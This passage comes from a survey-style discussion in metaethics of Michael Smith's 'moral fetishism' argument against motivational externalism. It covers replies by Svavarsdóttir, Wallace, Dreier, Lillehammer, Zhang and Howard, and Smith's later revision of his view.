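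Svavarsdóttir agrees that a desire is the wrong explanation for the driver, as it would be for someone with severe depression. But she says that having a desire involves tendencies to experience life, think and react emotionally in certain ways, as well as to behave in certain ways, and that a desire best explains some patterns of difference across all of these. This seems a good answer to the petrol-station case, because the two versions of the driver differ in a single turn of the wheel, whereas Patrick and Virginia differ in what they do, what they regret and how they see other people's troubles.

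Svavarsdóttir is more tentative about whether blameworthiness connects duties and reasons in the way Skorupski thinks, since someone might coherently hold that blame is never reasonable and still believe in duties. Her main suggestion is that people who accept that a moral judgment gives them a reason to act are already committed to morality, and that this commitment includes the desire to be moral. If so, the desire is still involved when a judgment of duty motivates someone by way of a judgment about reasons.

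Svavarsdóttir admits that she hasn't said which patterns call for a desire, and claims only that her view is plausible as "a working hypothesis". This concession is considerable because, if Patrick's cynicism blocks the normal effect of his judgments, he will behave much as he would if he lacked the desire to be moral. It is hard to see how we could tell the two cases apart by watching him.

This concession doesn't help Smith, however. If Skorupski is right, the voter's new judgment may have motivated her by itself, without a de dicto desire, even though moral judgments don't necessarily motivate. As the 2006 chapter points out, one can reject internalism and still hold that when moral judgments motivate, they do so on their own. Smith's argument assumes that anyone who denies the necessary connection must explain the voter's switch by a desire she already had.

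### Wallace's collective fetish

Wallace thinks that Svavarsdóttir has answered Smith, but that her account leaves good people open to a different charge of fetishism. He uses "fetishism" to mean an irrational interest in things that don't deserve it. A good person would be a fetishist in this sense if morality weren't worth caring about.

Wallace objects that Svavarsdóttir's explanation of moral conduct leaves open whether morality matters. For all she has told us, morality may be "a kind of collective fetish", and some people may just happen to want to be moral, as some happen to like clams. Wallace compares this to a village where everyone takes great care not to step on the cracks between paving stones, notices when others do, and feels bad about their own lapses. We could explain all this by a desire to avoid cracks and still not know whether cracks matter.

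Wallace thinks that moral considerations are genuine reasons for action, and that rational people are motivated by what they accept as reasons. So people who deliberate correctly and are otherwise rational will be motivated to do what morality requires. On this view, wanting to do right is a fitting response to the facts, not a matter of taste.

Svavarsdóttir grants that her account doesn't show that morality merits our concern, but she doesn't think a psychological account should. It can be a contingent fact that someone wants to be moral and still be true that he ought to want it. Similarly, someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, ought to conclude that the match is off, even though it is a contingent fact about him whether he does.

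In her 2006 chapter she goes further and accepts that, other things being equal, people ought to take their sincere moral judgments as guides to living. She recognizes the difficulty, which she credits to Nick Zangwill, that some people sincerely make terrible moral judgments. If a man believes he ought to be cruel for the sake of a cause but can't bring himself to do it, she thinks he may be showing a virtue more important than conscientiousness. So she defends the desire to be moral without claiming that it is always a person's best motive.

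Svavarsdóttir doubts that people who ignore their own moral judgments must be irrational, and offers her own jaywalking as a comparison. She accepts that the law applies to her and wouldn't object to a fine, but she crosses anyway, cautiously, unless there are young children around who might copy her. She says this may be a fault but is far from obviously irrational. She allows that something has gone wrong with someone who, while deciding what to do, counts a consideration for or against an act but is not motivated by it at all. Whether Patrick is irrational may therefore depend on whether he gives his obligation any weight when he decides what to do, or only admits to it when Virginia brings it up.

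Wallace also objects that the account misdescribes a good person's outlook. A good person thinks that an act's being right justifies doing it, and isn't just drawn to right acts as someone might be drawn to a sweet plum. Svavarsdóttir conceded in 2001 that this showed her view to be incomplete, but in 2006 she resisted the objection. She argued that to judge an act morally required is already to see it as making a claim on oneself, which is not how anyone thinks of a plum. The content of the desire to be moral includes the concepts used in that judgment, so a person who acts on the desire wants to do what she sees as morally justified.

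Svavarsdóttir doesn't think good people must be confident that their commitment to morality makes sense. People who ask "why be moral?" are often morally committed, and may go on caring about morality without finding an answer.

Wallace's question also arises for the good person as Smith describes her. If she cares about equality for its own sake, we can ask whether equality deserves that concern. Smith can answer by appealing to his theory that moral beliefs are about what we would all want if we were fully rational, but an externalist who accepted the theory could also use it to defend the desire to be moral.

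## How the argument fared afterwards

Svavarsdóttir answered Smith by defending the desire to be moral. Other externalists tried to explain the voter's switch without that desire. On their accounts, she begins to care about equality for its own sake on the evening she loses the argument, as Smith expects of a good person.

### Acquiring the new desire directly

Copp argued in *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997) that Smith had failed to show that people who feel no motivation to act on their moral beliefs are practically irrational. James Dreier built on Copp's work in 2000 by describing a "morally suggestible" person. On Bosco's account, whenever this person comes to believe that an act is right, she tends to acquire a desire to do it for its own sake, and she needn't have any desire about rightness. Similarly, a boy may come to like olives because his older sister likes them, but then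 eat them for the taste.

The morally suggestible person closely fits Smith's own description of good people. Lillehammer had already pointed out that externalists can accept that moral beliefs sometimes cause desires directly. They deny only that a person must be irrational when this doesn't happen. Tenenbaum's *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* presents Smith as arguing that, on the externalist view, it would be "an incredible coincidence" if a good person acquired a non-derivative desire every time she acquired a moral belief. But a settled disposition to form such desires would explain the pattern. Similarly, a bilingual upbringing can explain why a woman reliably answers her grandmother in Icelandic, without our supposing that reason requires it.

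Lillehammer also offers externalists an explanation that does appeal to rationality. He proposes that someone who judges an act right, and who really has a reason to do it, will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. On this account, a good person is someone for whom it is rational to act on her moral judgments, and who acts on them because she knows what morality requires. Suppose a man comes to believe that morality requires him to drown disabled newborns. Because he has no reason to do it, he needn't be irrational if he isn't motivated to, whereas Smith's principle implies that he must be irrational. Lillehammer adds that someone who followed her moral judgments no matter what they were could herself be accused of moral fetishism.

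One could call this proposal a form of conditional internalism with a second condition. But an externalist can accept it, because it allows that a rational person may be indifferent to what she judges right.

### Dreier's second-order desire

The morally suggestible person's disposition responds to beliefs about what is right, so it cannot guide her while she is unsure. Dreier therefore preferred a model in which the good person has a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. She desires to desire what is right. On Zhang's (2021) account of the model in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, when she judges that an act is right, her second-order desire produces a first-order desire to do it.

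Dreier compares the second-order desire to the aim of having a rewarding career. Someone with this aim may go into medicine, where she will have to adopt other aims, such as relieving her patients' pain. Philosophers call the original aim a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

In Dreier's example, David comes to judge it right to stop using chimps in medical research. His second-order desire gives him a desire to stop, which then operates by itself and isn't conditional on stopping being right. It may lead him to look for substitutes, or to try to stop colleagues who carry on. The desire to be moral that Svavarsdóttir describes would instead motivate David to stop because stopping is right, at least at first.

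Dreier thinks nobody can reasonably object to wanting to have the right desires, though Smith could complain that this is as self-absorbed as wanting to do right. If a woman who doesn't yet know what makes acts right told us she didn't hope to care about those things once she found out, we would doubt that she was a good person.

Dreier also says that David's new desire depends on the second-order desire only for its origin. Tenenbaum illustrates this kind of dependence with Larry, who may have fallen in love with his wife because he was attracted to chess players. That attraction is part of the history of his desire to save her life, but it doesn't make the desire objectionably derivative. The desire would be objectionably derivative if he cared for her only insofar as morality demanded it.

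Tenenbaum finds it hard to say what "derivative" could mean if Smith's objection is to work. If a derivative desire is a desire for something that causes something else one wants, the objection doesn't apply to externalists, because helping the poor is an instance of doing right, not the cause of a separate event of doing right. If a desire is instead derivative whenever it depends on any other mental state, then Smith's own voter has a derivative desire, since hers depends on her new belief about how she should vote.

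Dreier's model shares a difficulty with Svavarsdóttir's account, because if David later decides that the research is justified, he will still want to stop it. Dreier could add another second-order desire, to lose desires for what one no longer thinks right, but people don't always lose the desires they want to lose.

Zhang grants that Dreier avoids fetishism, but objects that his model turns into a form of internalism. The objection relies on Smith's view that a fully rational person's desires are coherent and unified. A traveler who wants to take the bus to work, the train to nearby cities and a plane when she goes abroad would have more unified desires if she also wanted, in general, to travel in the most affordable and convenient way. Similarly, Zhang argues, a woman who wants to treat her friends well, keep her promises and avoid hurting anyone would have more unified desires if she also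 desired to desire what she judges right. So rationality requires this second-order desire, and a fully rational person will necessarily have some motivation to act on her moral judgments.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord had doubted that general desires make us more rational in this way. He found it hard to see how a man who wants coffee ice cream would become more rational by also acquiring a general desire for ice cream. Zhang replies that a suitable general desire would explain the specific one and make it seem less arbitrary.

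Even if that is right, the woman in the argument already has several moral desires that need unifying, whereas Patrick has no interest in morality. His desires could be perfectly coherent without a second-order desire to want what is right, and an argument for internalism has to cover people like him.

The argument also has a consequence Smith would not want. An ordinary desire to do whatever is right would unify the woman's concerns for her friends and her promises at least as well as a desire about her desires would. If rationality requires this kind of unity, it seems to require the desire that Smith called a fetish.

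### When affection fails

Smith's other disputed premise is that the de dicto desire is a vice. Lillehammer argues against this with three cases. In the first, a man who has always thought that morality demands little comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has, perhaps even his life. At first, only his desire to do what is right moves him to make the sacrifice. It might be admirable if he later came to care more directly about what he is doing, but we could forgive him for not doing so immediately.

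In the second case, a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but for the moment she doesn't care about them. She goes home because she wants to do what is right.

In the third case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer. His son will be executed if he goes to the police and will get away with it otherwise. He judges that he should go, and he goes. Lillehammer asks why a good person would need an underived desire to send his son to his death. Smith could answer that the father might care directly about justice or the victim's family. But if he felt only horror and went because it was right, it would be harsh to call his motive a vice.

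In 2002, Jonas Olson proposed that the desire to do right can act as a "safety device" when more direct concerns aren't strong enough. Bosco reports Olson's example of a host who invites a self-absorbed friend to a party. The host doesn't care much about the friend's hurt feelings, but thinks it would be wrong to make him very sad by leaving him out.

Teemu Toppinen defended Smith's argument in 2004. But according to Bosco, even he acknowledged the suggestion that people sometimes need a de dicto desire to resist temptation, and that acting on it may be "morally preferable and reasonable". A defender of Smith can say this and still prefer internalism. On this view, good people act on the reasons that make an act right, and they are no worse for also acting on the thought that it is right. Internalists can easily accept both claims, since they think the judgment that an act is right itself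 brings with it a direct concern.

Tenenbaum thinks that Olson is probably right about such cases but that they don't refute Smith, who needs to claim only that good people *reliably* acquire direct concerns, not that they act on them every time. This saves part of Smith's argument by giving up the charge of vice. The woman at the party would be better off if she still cared about her husband's feelings, but her fault that evening is her indifference to him, not her desire to do right, which keeps her from hurting him.

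Bosco adds a version of Smith's voter, called Sean, who becomes convinced that he should vote for the social democrats, although the libertarians would be better for his finances. Sean decides that doing right matters more, and so he wants to vote for the social democrats. Bosco points out that it is no accident that Sean does the right thing, and that it would be odd to call his motive vicious. Smith could say that a better man would have been thinking of poor families. Perhaps so, but a desire to do right could help most voters who have money at stake.

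### The health-conscious eater

Bosco also asks whether a de dicto desire seems like a vice outside morality. In Bosco's example, Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on dietitians and doctors to tell her what is healthy. By Smith's reasoning, she would seem to be a health fetishist and ought to care directly about what makes food healthy, such as its vitamins. Yet she seems merely health-conscious, and a special devotion to a particular health food, such as spirulina, would be stranger.

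The comparison is less damaging to Smith than it first appears. We expect people to care about their friends and children for their own sake, but not about spirulina, because food is healthy only by being good for the person who eats it. Smith's complaint was that the fetishist treats friends and children as if they mattered only because of something else.

Leafy vegetables high in vitamin K are healthy for most people, but doctors advise patients on the blood thinner warfarin to avoid them. If Haley wanted vitamin K for its own sake, she would need a different desire as soon as she started taking the drug. Because she wants whatever is healthy, she can change her diet while keeping the same desire.

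Moral considerations can depend on circumstances in much the same way. Nathan Howard's paper *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* mentions a fair division of disputed land that would be wrong because its effects would be catastrophic. A mediator who cared only about fairness would go ahead with it. If she also wanted to do what was right, she would have a reason to check whether the division was wrong. The example shows why this de dicto desire could be useful even to someone with plenty of direct concerns. But the mediator might also check because she cares about the people who live there, so the example doesn't establish that every good person needs the de dicto desire.

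### Whether a little of the desire is already too much

Svavarsdóttir's main reply to Smith was that the desire to be moral is only one of a good person's motives. Copp made a similar point with the example of Dena, who cares about the well-being and fair treatment of her friends and family. Copp sees no reason to think less of her if she keeps all these concerns and also acquires a desire to do whatever is right.

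In *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, Zhang argues that Dena has become a fetishist all the same. Borrowing Wallace's definition, Zhang counts any interest in something that doesn't merit it as a fetish. Zhang's example is Bob, who collects shoes, treats them almost as companions and has developed an erotic interest in them. Bob may also love many other things, but he is still a shoe fetishist. Likewise, if rightness doesn't merit our concern, Dena is a fetishist even though she also loves her friends.

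So everything depends on whether rightness merits concern. Zhang's argument that it doesn't runs as follows.

1. A good person's reasons for doing an act are the same as the reasons why the act is right.
2. If the act's rightness were one of her reasons, it would therefore be one of the things that make the act right.
3. But an act can't be right because it is right. It is right because it saves a life, for example, or keeps a promise.
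4. So rightness is not one of a good person's reasons, and it is not worth caring about for its own sake.

In *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, Howard gives a related argument. Tallness is a measure of height and doesn't itself have a height. If rightness is similarly a measure of how strongly moral reasons support an act, someone who wants rightness itself wants the measure and not what it measures.

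Zhang is correct that Svavarsdóttir's point about several motives doesn't answer this charge. It answers a different one, Smith's complaint that the externalist's good person cares about *just one thing*. But the step from the third claim to the fourth is doubtful. A detective, for example, wants to arrest the person who is really guilty. The suspect's fingerprints and false alibi are evidence against him and his guilt is not, but it would still be bizarre to tell the detective that guilt isn't worth caring about. Similarly, even if rightness adds nothing to the case for an act, a person deciding what to do can sensibly care whether the act is right.

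Someone who wants to do what is right also doesn't have to ignore an act's other features. Strandberg points out that such a person thinks the act is right because of those features. If she wants to give money to a charity because she believes giving is right, and then learns that none of the money reaches anyone in need, she may well decide that giving isn't right and lose her motivation to give.

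Zhang faces a further difficulty, because Smith's good person seems to have the desire too. Tenenbaum argues that a virtuous person presumably believes that it is right to do what is right. On Smith's view, if she is practically rational, she will therefore be motivated to do what is right, under that description. Smith can allow this, because he objected to deriving all one's other moral concerns from the desire. But Zhang objects to the desire itself, even as a partial motive, and so has to condemn the good people internalists describe as well as those externalists describe.

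### Howard's third reading

Howard agrees with Smith that, by common-sense standards, it is bad to desire rightness as such, but he thinks de dicto and de re are not the only ways to read a report of such a desire. He draws on the linguist Janet Fodor, who showed in 1979 that reports of what people want can have a third meaning.

Howard's example is Jules, who wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger. On the de re reading, Jules wants one particular burger, which happens to be a Big Kahuna. On the de dicto reading, he wants a burger that he thinks of as a Big Kahuna. Now suppose that a slice of pineapple and yellow hibiscus sauce make a burger a Big Kahuna. Jules has tried one without learning its name, and now he craves any burger with that combination. He wants a Big Kahuna, even though he has no particular burger in mind and doesn't think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna. Howard calls this the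 non-specific reading.

A person can want to do what is right in the same way. She wants to do acts of a certain kind because of the features that make them right, without having a particular act in mind or thinking of the acts as right. This reading seems to keep what is attractive about each of the usual ones. Since she cares about what makes acts right, she isn't alienated from honesty or from her friends. She also differs from Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers honestly only because a good reputation is profitable. He wants to do something that is in fact right, but he doesn't care about what makes it right.

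Howard doesn't fully endorse the proposal, because it relies on disputed claims about when a report of someone's desire is true. It also concerns the best kind of moral motive and doesn't explain the voter's switch. If equality is part of what really makes policies right, then a voter with Howard's desire already cared about equality when she was a libertarian. If she didn't, we still need to know how her new judgment led her to care about it. Externalists could use the proposal to describe the person she becomes, but they would need Svavarsdóttir's desire, or a disposition like Copp's, to explain how she becomes that person.

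### Smith after thirty years

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith still believes that moral facts give everyone reasons for action, whatever they want. But he gives up his argument in *The Moral Problem* that fully rational people would all end up with the same basic desires.

Smith explains the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both reason carefully and consider each other's premises, but one becomes a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them had reasoned from good premises, yet their agreement was supposed to establish what is desirable. In the book, Smith had tried to exclude bad reasoners by citing groupthink and intellectual arrogance, but he now considers that solution inadequate.

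Smith's new theory starts from what it is to be an agent, someone who acts on beliefs and desires. An ideal agent would do what she has most reason to do as reliably as possible, including over time and among other agents. Smith argues that she must therefore want everyone to have the abilities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. All ideal agents would share these two desires, even if they differed in other ways.

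The article doesn't return to the fetishism argument, but two of its changes to Smith's position affect that argument. In 1994, Smith appealed to common sense to show that the de dicto desire is a vice, and he thought that philosophers who analyzed moral concepts differently were mistaken about concepts they shared with him. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined. If it is, appealing to common sense about good people's motives is less persuasive, especially when so many philosophers have considered cases like the woman at the party and seen no vice.

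The second change concerns self-control. Smith says that an ideal agent must be able to get herself to do what she believes she has most reason to do, even when she doesn't already want to do it most. If she lost her desire not to interfere with other people, she could use this ability to leave them alone anyway. He allows that the ability might work through a desire to be rational, or as a reflex. Either way, it serves much the same purpose as Olson's safety device.
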